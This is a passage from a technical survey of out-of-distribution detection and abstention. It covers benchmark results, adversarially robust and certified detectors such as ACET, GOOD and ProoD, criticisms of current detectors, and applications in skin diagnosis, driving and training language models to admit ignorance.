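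The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD series accepted. HyperTF, the paper's own method, analyses both the shape and the frequencies of a signal and scores it by its distance from the training data. The UCR datasets have one measurement channel and the UEA datasets have several.

| Training | Score | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | confidence | 72.6% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
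| HyperTF, no outliers | distance | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| HyperTF with outliers | distance | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Detection based on an ordinary network's confidence accepted 67.0% of near-OOD series in UCR and 62.5% in UEA. Outlier Exposure made detection worse in both. Training with outliers slightly improved HyperTF's detection in three of the four settings and worsened it in the fourth. It also lowered HyperTF's F1 score for classifying known series, from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

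Much of Outlier Exposure's poor result may come from scoring it by confidence. When Lunardi and colleagues scored HyperTF by confidence instead of distance, it accepted 84.6% of near-OOD series in UEA. They did not report Outlier Exposure with a distance score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Outlier Exposure's training loss.

The benchmark may also be easier than real use. Its preprocessing stretches or shrinks each series to the length of the known data, and copies or drops channels as needed, so that every series fits the same network. A detector may respond to these alterations instead of to the unfamiliar signal.

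## Testing on unseen and adversarial inputs

The confidence loss lowers confidence on the uncertainty dataset, but a deployed classifier also receives inputs unlike any in that dataset. The separation theorem covers only inputs near the examples, so experiments are needed to test whether confidence is also low on inputs farther away.

Hein and colleagues used blurred noise images, made from shuffled or random pixels, as outliers and trained networks to be unsure about them. The table shows average confidence and AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

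| Test images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, noise-trained | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

Low confidence generalised to images of house numbers, whose smooth backgrounds may resemble blurred noise, but not to images of classrooms or CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training photographs.

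New classes are especially hard to detect when they come from the same source as the training data, as DCM's near-OOD results showed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers whose known classes all come from one domain. One detector, using features from a separate teacher network, had an FPR95 (lower is better) of 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain. The paper calls detecting new classes within the same domain largely unsolved.

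### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network becomes linear far enough along any straight line. Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost every input $x$, the network's confidence at $\alpha x$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, provided that no two logits have the same slope in any of the network's linear regions. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

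Suppose a network with one input and two classes has training data around −1 and 1, and three ReLU units produce this gap between its logits:

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,-x) - 1.5\max(0,x-2)$$

The third unit reduces the slope from 2 to 0.5 beyond $x = 2$, as training on outliers there might do.

| $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence after dividing logits by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
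| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.999998 | 0.786 |
| 200 | 103 | 1.000 | 0.99997 |

A smaller slope delays the rise in confidence, and so does temperature scaling, but only a slope of exactly zero would prevent it.

Radial basis function networks do not have this problem. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on training points, and Hein and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities become nearly uniform far from the data. For example, if the gap between two classes' logits is $4e^{-(x-1)^2} - 4e^{-(x+1)^2}$, confidence is 0.98 at $x = 1$ but 0.50 at $x = 4$, where both bumps are close to zero.

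### What training data cannot reveal

Even a classifier that becomes unsure far from the known inputs may accept unknown inputs that lie among them. Suppose known inputs have a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one hospital, all unknown inputs fall between 0.9 and 1, while in another they fall between 0 and 0.1. A detector trained only on known inputs gets the same data in both cases. It could reject both ends, but it would then reject 20% of the known inputs, while the best rule for either hospital rejects 10%. If the unknown inputs could lie in more places, the detector would have to reject more of the known inputs to cover them all.

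Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study such limits using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which concerns whether enough training data can bring a learner close to the best available rule. They give a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy, and use it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings. They add that some of the assumptions behind these results may fail in practice, so detectors may still work.

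Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also find the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary by problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and for each learnable case they provide an algorithm and an estimate of the data it needs. An engineer who doesn't know which problem applies may still not know how much data is enough.

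An uncertainty dataset helps because it indicates where the unknown inputs lie. In the example, a few unknown slides from the right hospital would show which end of the range to reject.

### Small changes that raise confidence

A classifier that is unsure about an outlier may still be confident about a nearly identical image. An attacker can compute how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Experiments usually limit how much each pixel can change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a change of about 2.5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is hardly visible.

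Researchers report up to three AUROCs for a detector. The clean AUROC uses unaltered outliers. The attacked AUROC uses the highest-confidence version of each outlier that an attack could find, so a better attack might lower it. The guaranteed AUROC uses a proven upper limit on the confidence of every permitted version of each outlier, so no permitted change to the outliers can bring the AUROC below this value.

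Outlier Exposure offers little protection against adversarial attacks. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with it and used CIFAR-100 images as the outliers. The AUROC was 92.4% on clean images and 11.0% after an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An AUROC this far below 50% means the altered outliers usually received higher confidence than CIFAR-10 images.

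Adversarial tests measure the worst case. Random scanner noise is very unlikely to match a pattern chosen to raise confidence, so a hospital with no attackers should expect results much closer to those on clean inputs.

### Training on the worst neighbour

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which Hein and colleagues introduced, searches for the worst version of each outlier during training and lowers confidence there:

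$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \in D_{\text{unc}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(u)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss that penalises confidence, and the subscript $\infty$ means that $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel separately. There are too many permitted images to check them all, so each training step uses 40 small gradient steps to search for one with a high loss.

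In the original experiments, the outliers were noise images and $\varepsilon$ was 0.3. On attacked noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained without this search had an average confidence of 98.5% and an AUROC of 3.2%. ACET lowered the confidence to 11.2% and raised the AUROC to 99.9%, with no loss of classification accuracy. But it did no better than the other network on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, where its AUROC was 85.2%.

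ACET also reduced overconfidence on inputs further from the training data, but did not eliminate it. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the ordinary network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of them, compared with 3.4% for the ACET network. An ACET network trained on house numbers was still over 95% confident on 50.2% of such images.

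The search for bad neighbours can also protect familiar images. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combine ACET with adversarial training in a method they call RATIO. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the correct label on the worst version of each labelled image. Their attacks can change a familiar image by at most 0.5 and an outlier by at most 1.0, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with AUROCs averaged over several outlier collections.

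| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training on familiar images | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

RATIO was the most robust on both kinds of image but reduced accuracy by 2.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy more, from 81.5% to 74.4%, and protected less well, with an AUROC of 54.5% under attack. Augustin and colleagues could not train ACET successfully on that dataset.

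Neither method guarantees anything about images that the attack did not find. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an attacked AUROC of 88.0% for ACET on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. A year later, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) measured 4.6% for a retrained ACET network in the same kind of test. The retrained network had a different design and different training outliers, and it faced different attacks. They also found that ACET training sometimes produced almost no robustness.

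### Interval bounds

A proof has to cover every permitted image at once. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each pixel with a range of values and calculating the range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If a linear layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and its inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its outputs lie between

$$\underline{z} = W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{z} = W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b$$

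where $W_+$ keeps the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. A positive weight gives its largest contribution when the input is largest, and a negative weight when the input is smallest.

Take an outlier with two pixels, 0.5 and 0.2, and let each change by up to 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the first class has the logit $z_1 = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.2$, which is 0.6 for the unaltered image. Its limits are

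$$\underline{z}_1 = 2(0.4) - 3(0.3) + 0.2 = 0.1, \qquad \overline{z}_1 = 2(0.6) - 3(0.1) + 0.2 = 1.1$$

Confidence depends on the gap between logits, so subtracting them before taking limits gives tighter limits on confidence. If the second class has the logit $z_2 = x_1 + x_2$, the gap $z_1 - z_2$ is $x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.2$, which is at most $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4$. Subtracting the lower limit of $z_2$, 0.5, from the upper limit of $z_1$ would give 0.6, which no single permitted image can reach. The opposite gap, $z_2 - z_1$, is at most 0.6. The first class therefore has a probability of at most 0.60 and the second at most 0.65, so confidence cannot exceed 0.65 for any permitted image. On the unaltered image it is 0.52.

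These limits are exact for one linear layer. In a deeper network, the method treats each layer's outputs as if they could all reach their limits at once, although one image may not be able to produce that combination. This makes the ranges wider than necessary.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), trains the network to lower the upper limit on its confidence around each outlier. This was too strict for CIFAR-10, because the web photographs they used as outliers included some of its classes. A version called GOOD-80 therefore applies the worst-case limit only to the 80% of outliers for which it is easiest to meet, and uses only the unaltered image for the rest. The table gives the 2020 results for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

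| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD-80's guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is below chance, but it is higher than the 11.0% that Outlier Exposure scores under attack, so GOOD-80 provably withstands the worst case better. GOOD matched the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. However, that design was shallow, because the bounds become too loose in deep networks, and it was less accurate than standard networks.

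The guarantees were strong on easier data. With house numbers as the known images, CIFAR-10 images as the outliers and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, GOOD-100 had an accuracy of 96.3%, a clean AUROC of 99.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1%.

GOOD also improved detection of some unaltered outliers that were unlike its training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, with web photographs as outliers, and tested them on handwritten letters. GOOD-100's average confidence was 98.4% on digits but 27.1% on letters, where Outlier Exposure's was 87.9%. However, GOOD-100's guarantee was nearly worthless on letters, with a guaranteed AUROC of 3.3% for $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

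### Density models that take over far away

Interval bounds limit confidence near particular outliers but don't control it in the rest of the space. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, address distant inputs with a method called CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty). It adds two density models to an ordinary classifier, one for the training data, $p_{\text{in}}$, and one for the outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$. If known inputs and outliers are equally common, the probability of class $k$ is

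$$f_k(x) = q(x)\,s_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{C}, \qquad q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $s_k$ is the classifier's own probability. This is the same expression as the optimum of the confidence loss, but here it is part of the network's design.

Both density models are mixtures of Gaussians, and training keeps the outlier bumps wider than the familiar ones. Wider bumps fade more slowly, so $q$ falls towards zero far from the data. Suppose there are two classes and one feature, and each density is a single Gaussian centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the training data and 2 for the outliers. Even if the ReLU classifier is completely certain everywhere, the joint model's confidence falls:

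| $x$ | $q$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.000003 | 0.50 |

Meinke and Hein prove how far an input has to be from every training example for confidence to be within a chosen margin of uniform. They also derive an upper limit on confidence in a region around any input. Around noise images, they found regions in which a ten-class CCU network's confidence could not exceed 11%. They then attacked networks within these regions, counting an attack as successful if it produced noise with higher confidence than the median familiar image. No attack succeeded against CCU. On CIFAR-10, attacks always succeeded against Outlier Exposure and never against ACET.

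CCU had an error rate of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the error rates were 25.9% and 23.3%. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers for CIFAR-10, CCU's clean AUROC was 94.2%, close to Outlier Exposure's 95.3%.

CCU's guarantee does not extend to inputs near real photographs, because simple Gaussian mixtures cannot separate one kind of photograph from another. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, CCU's AUROC for CIFAR-100 images fell from 93.0% to 23.3% under adversarial attack, and its guaranteed AUROC was zero.

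### A certified discriminator

Meinke and colleagues combined the ideas behind GOOD and CCU in ProoD. It uses CCU's formula but gets $q$ from a small binary network, the discriminator, trained to separate familiar images from outliers. Interval bounds limit $q$ around each outlier, and this limits the confidence of the whole system:

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{C-1}{C}\,q_{\max} + \frac{1}{C}$$

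With ten classes and $q_{\max} = 0.3$, confidence is at most 0.37, whatever the main classifier outputs. The main classifier can therefore be any deep network, and only the small discriminator needs interval bounds. Engineers train the discriminator first and freeze it, then train the main classifier with Outlier Exposure on the joint prediction.

ProoD also solves the problem of distant inputs by forcing every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The features entering that layer come from ReLUs, so they are never negative. As an input moves further from the data, at least one feature normally keeps growing, which lowers the discriminator's logit. For example, if the logit is $5 - h$, where $h$ is the growing feature, $q$ falls from 0.98 at $h = 1$ to 0.0000003 at $h = 20$. As $q$ approaches zero, the joint prediction approaches uniform.

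The discriminator is trained as if half of all inputs were outliers, which makes $q$ too low for ordinary use. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's logit, which weakens the guarantee. For CIFAR-10 they chose $\Delta = 3$, which multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by 20. A limit of 0.05 on $q$ rises to 0.51, and with ten classes the limit on confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.56.

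The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. ATOM, another adversarial training method, selects informative outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
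| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD kept Outlier Exposure's accuracy and its detection performance on unattacked inputs, while GOOD-80 lost more than seven points of accuracy. GOOD-80 scored higher under attack, at 76.8%, but a stronger attack might lower that considerably, whereas ProoD's worst case must lie between 53.3% and 54.1%.

The guarantee was weaker on CIFAR-100, where ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was 19.7%. It was slightly stronger on larger photographs of nine groups of animals. With flowers as outliers, ProoD had an accuracy of 97.3%, a clean AUROC of 96.9% and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.5%.

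An AUROC just above 50% is of little use for abstention. Meinke and colleagues also found that, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, no existing method could give a useful limit on the share of altered outliers accepted. A hospital could not rely on any of these certificates to catch most altered outliers.

### Defences since 2025

Attacks remain a problem for current detectors. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe even leading ones as highly susceptible. Their defence, ROSS, works with a network that has already been trained. It adds random noise to several copies of an input, scores each copy with an existing method such as energy, and takes the median $m$ of the scores. It also measures their typical distance from the median, $s$. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs, and the final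 score is

$$\min(t, m) + \max(0, m-t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

where $t$ is the median score that 95% of familiar images exceed and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for stable scores. With $t = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $m = 0.8$, an input gets 1.0 if $s$ is 0.05 but only 0.85 if $s$ is 0.2. An input with $m = 0.5$ gets no bonus, because distant outliers can have scores that are stable but low.

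A change tuned to one exact image is less likely to work on all its noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues tested attacks that made outliers look familiar or familiar images look like outliers, and reported AUROCs up to 40 points higher than those of earlier methods. More noise improves robustness but worsens detection on unaltered inputs. ROSS also has to run the network once for every copy. It doesn't certify individual images, so its results can be compared with the AUROCs of GOOD and ProoD under attack, but not with their guaranteed AUROCs.

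*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) returns to adversarial training. It also smooths the loss landscape (how the loss varies with the network's weights) so that the network learns more robust internal features. The paper points out that some earlier detectors unnecessarily rejected attacked familiar images by treating them as out-of-distribution. ProoD does not address this problem, since it defends only against attacks on outliers.

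### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that improving scores and training will not fix OOD detection, because most detectors do not measure what users want to know, which is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known label applies, and distance in feature space measures whether the input's features are unusual.

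They support this with a test of how much information a classifier's features contain. They trained a linear detector on the features of ImageNet images and a particular set of outliers, and treated its performance on new images as the best that any method using those features could achieve. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the detector's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes. Practical methods did worse because they had to work without the outliers.

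Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. Li, Lu and colleagues used the outliers to choose the most informative directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of a standard distance score by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so researchers can't choose the right directions until they know what the detector has to detect.

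A perfect model of the training data would not solve the problem either. In one example, known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred at 0 has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. A model centred far to the left fits the data badly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because its score falls steadily towards the unknown inputs.

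The criticism also applies to Outlier Exposure, because the network still has only the known classes to choose from, and the features that reveal one kind of outlier may not reveal another. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the training also made their network less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, so they recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with such changes or flag them.

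### How far the criticism reaches

The argument is strongest against classifiers trained only on known classes, because training with outliers provides some of the information they lack. As the section on training targets explained, a reject class or energy fine-tuning can estimate $q$, the probability that an input came from the training data rather than from the outliers, which is close to what Li, Lu and colleagues want detectors to estimate. They accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent the inputs expected after deployment, but consider this unrealistic in many cases, such as driving, where each surprise is different. DCM is designed for cases where such examples are available, and its results on unrelated image collections show how much these examples can help.

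The loss of accuracy under changed conditions may also depend on which outliers are used. Li, Lu and colleagues used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers, and two of their three tests of changed conditions, STL-10 and CINIC-10, also contain ImageNet photographs. The network may have learned to be unsure about that style of image even when the class was familiar. The third test used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the shared source can explain only part of the effect. When Choi and colleagues minimised confidence on the network's own mistakes instead of on outliers, accuracy at unseen hospitals rose.

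Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found one in which a class from the training data was included among the supposed outliers. The detector's AUROC was 32.6% because it correctly treated that class as familiar, and rose to 91.1% under a corrected test protocol. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li, Lu and colleagues' argument. It also found a gap between detectors with and without access to outliers, and correcting the benchmark does not give the detectors without access the information they lack.

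## Using abstention in medicine, driving and language models

An abstention is useful only if someone or something can take over. At 95% accuracy, DCM could answer only about 40% of cases from unseen hospitals, so pathologists at a laboratory that receives 1,000 such slides a day would have to read about 600. At five minutes per slide, that is 50 hours of work a day. If the staff have only 30, slides pile up or someone loosens the threshold and accepts more errors.

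The handover also takes time. A slide can wait until the next morning, but a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in the ten seconds its driver might need to look up and take control. The car therefore needs an automatic fallback, such as braking, for anything it detects too late for the driver to respond.

Some rules cover the handover from the system to a person. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping in its lane. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state, but it sets no error rate for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

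The hospital should also record every referred slide with its score, the threshold and the pathologist's diagnosis. Engineers can use these slides to recalibrate the threshold, update the uncertainty dataset or, once there are enough of one kind, add a new class. But the record will not include the classifier's confident mistakes, because those slides are not referred. If the system accepts 400 slides a day and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 20 such mistakes a day. If pathologists also read a random tenth of the accepted slides, they will find about two of them a day.

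Abstention helps little when there is no safe fallback. In a clinic without a specialist, a classifier that abstains may leave the patient with no diagnosis, and a car that stops in a motorway tunnel creates a new danger. Abstaining in such cases does almost as much harm as a mistake, so under Chow's rule the classifier should answer even when it is very unsure. The engineer then needs a more accurate classifier or a safer default action, and better uncertainty estimates will not replace either.

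### Rare skin conditions

Many diseases are too rare for a classifier to learn individually, but together they are common. Roy, Ren and colleagues studied this problem in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), using 14,427 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The known classes were the 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases. The other 199 conditions made up 22% of the cases.

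Roy and colleagues used 68 of the rare conditions as training outliers, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, so every rare condition in the test was new to the network. This is a near-OOD test because all the photographs show skin conditions and come from the same clinics. The table gives one pretrained network's results, averaged over five training runs. A lower FPR95 is better.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
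|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, plain confidence | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One reject class | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |

The uniform target barely helped. A single reject class worked better, and giving each of the 68 training conditions its own class worked better still, perhaps because dozens of unrelated diseases were no longer grouped into one class. The suspicion score is then the sum of the probabilities of those 68 classes.

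The hierarchical loss adds a second term that depends only on this total. Suppose the network gives a case of a rare disease a probability of 0.2 for the right disease, 0.5 for other rare diseases and 0.3 for common ones. The ordinary loss is 1.61, but the second term is 0.36 because 70% of the probability is already on rare diseases. This helps with conditions that are absent from training, since the network can spread its probability over several rare diseases and still reject the case. The second term needs a small weight, as raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on common conditions to 50.5% and AUROC to 71.3%.

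The accuracy benefit did not carry over to other starting networks. When Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other kinds of pretraining, the hierarchical loss still had an AUROC about two points higher than a single reject class each time, but accuracy on common conditions fell by two to five points.

Training on more outliers helped, but each increase helped less than the one before. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 rare conditions in training, 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases grew along with the number of conditions, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

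The best system combined five networks with different pretraining and reached an AUROC of 83.0%. For rare conditions that can cause death or permanent harm, its AUROC was 89.2%, based on 64 cases. It was 94.3% for patients with the darkest skin, but that group included only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones, too few to show that the system works well for them.

Roy and colleagues also assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, 0.5 to abstaining on a common condition and 0 to abstaining on a rare one. Under these penalties, if the system's diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right when the condition is common, the system should abstain once the probability of a rare condition exceeds 29%.

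That probability depends on how common the rare conditions are. They made up 44% of the test cases, twice their share of the whole dataset. Photographs that give a 29% probability at the test set's rate would give only 12% at the whole dataset's rate, so a threshold chosen on the test set would lead to too many referrals. The costs are also the same for every wrong diagnosis, whether the missed condition is harmless or deadly, and are based on the assumption that the patient can see a clinician. Because the cases were historical, the study could not measure whether clinicians who received the referrals would have made better decisions.

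### Unknown objects on the road

A driving system must locate unfamiliar objects within an image. Semantic segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) applied the confidence loss to such a network pixel by pixel.

They started with a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes. They then trained it for four more epochs, each time mixing the 2,975 Cityscapes training images with 297 everyday photographs from COCO that contained no people, cars or other Cityscapes objects. They gave the confidence loss nine times the weight of the classification loss, whereas Outlier Exposure gave it half the weight. For a second, weaker network, they gave it a third of the weight.

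The suspicion score is the entropy of a pixel's class probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. If a pixel on a kerb is equally likely to be road or pavement, its confidence is only 0.5, but its suspicion score is also low, at 0.24. An even split over three classes scores 0.37. A threshold of 0.3 therefore flags pixels split evenly over three or more classes, but not those split between two.

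Chan and colleagues tested the network on LostAndFound, which has 1,203 images with obstacles on the road, and on 30 Fishyscapes images, which are street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. In the table, FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

| Test images | FPR95, before | FPR95, after | AUPR, before | AUPR, after |
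|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 35% | 9% | 46% | 76% |
| Fishyscapes | 18% | 5% | 28% | 81% |

The stronger network remained almost as good at its original task, with the average overlap between predicted and true regions falling from 90% to 89%. For the weaker network, it fell from 80% to 76%. Variety in the outliers mattered here too. Earlier researchers had used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as outliers, but Chan and colleagues found that this did not generalise to the obstacles in either test.

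Even with an FPR95 of 9%, a car could not brake for every flagged pixel. Unknown objects cover only 0.7% of the pixels in LostAndFound, so about 93% of the flagged pixels would be false alarms. Chan and colleagues therefore group neighbouring flagged pixels into objects and use a second, simple classifier to discard likely false alarms, based on features such as each group's size, shape and average entropy.

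| System | Entropy threshold | False alarms | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 |
| Ordinary network, second classifier | 0.3 | 412 | 302 |
| Outlier-trained network | 0.3 | 8,068 | 191 |
| Outlier-trained network, second classifier | 0.3 | 290 | 308 |

Chan and colleagues report that their full method makes 52% fewer errors than the best ordinary network, 598 instead of 1,242. Most of this improvement comes from the second classifier, which reduces the ordinary network's errors to 714 without outlier training. Outlier training then removes about 120 false alarms and leaves the number of missed objects almost unchanged.

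The second classifier also learned from other LostAndFound objects, so it might do worse on different roads. The full method still missed nearly one object in five, judging by its reported F1 score, even though one correctly flagged pixel counted as a detection.

A car can respond to an unknown object without identifying it, since it should usually avoid the object whether it is a pallet or a mattress. But the full method raised about one false alarm for every four images, and braking for each one would cause accidents. The car would have to confirm the object in later frames or with another sensor, which leaves less time to stop. Chan and colleagues leave the choice of fallback to the vehicle's designers. They suggest collecting the detected objects to decide whether the network needs a new class.

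### Training a language model to admit ignorance

Language models also give confident answers to unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers tend to mirror the responses it saw in fine-tuning for questions beyond its knowledge. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on questions about where people were born, including some people too obscure for the model to know. If the training answers give those people's birthplaces, the model learns to respond with a plausible birthplace when asked about other obscure people. The engineer can teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases by using that as the training answer for the obscure people instead.

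*R-Tuning* (2023) uses this effect to train models to decline questions. One version replaces the answers to questions the model cannot answer with a refusal. The main version keeps the correct answers and adds a statement of whether the model is sure. In tests, models trained with the refusal version declined most unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely did. As in DCM for selective classification, examples count as unknown if the model gets them wrong.

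The sorting of questions into known and unknown can be crude. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers to each question and marking the question as unknown only if all of them were wrong. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 answers is correct, so the question would usually count as known and the model would learn to answer it.

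Training a language model to say "I don't know" resembles training a classifier towards a uniform prediction, but the target output is different. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands, so a uniform prediction would produce gibberish. "I don't know" is a confident prediction of particular words, which makes it more like a reject class. A model may also spread its probability evenly while being certain of the answer, for example by dividing it between "Paris" and "It is Paris". A written refusal has no adjustable threshold, so an engineer who wants fewer refusals has to retrain the model, change its instructions or find a separate score.

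Reinforcement learning can set the threshold through rewards. An earlier method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average reward for answering is $2p - 1$, so the model should abstain when $p$ is below 0.5. This is Chow's rule with a referral counted as half as bad as a mistake. A penalty of 9 for wrong answers would raise the threshold to 0.9.

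Pan and colleagues keep these rewards but change how strongly abstentions affect training. For each question, the model generates eight responses, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose one response is right, five are wrong and two abstain. After subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, the right answer has a weight of 2.12, each abstention 0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. Their method, TIAR, then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the abstentions, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that are right. Here $\hat{p}$ is one sixth, so each abstention's weight rises to 1.37.

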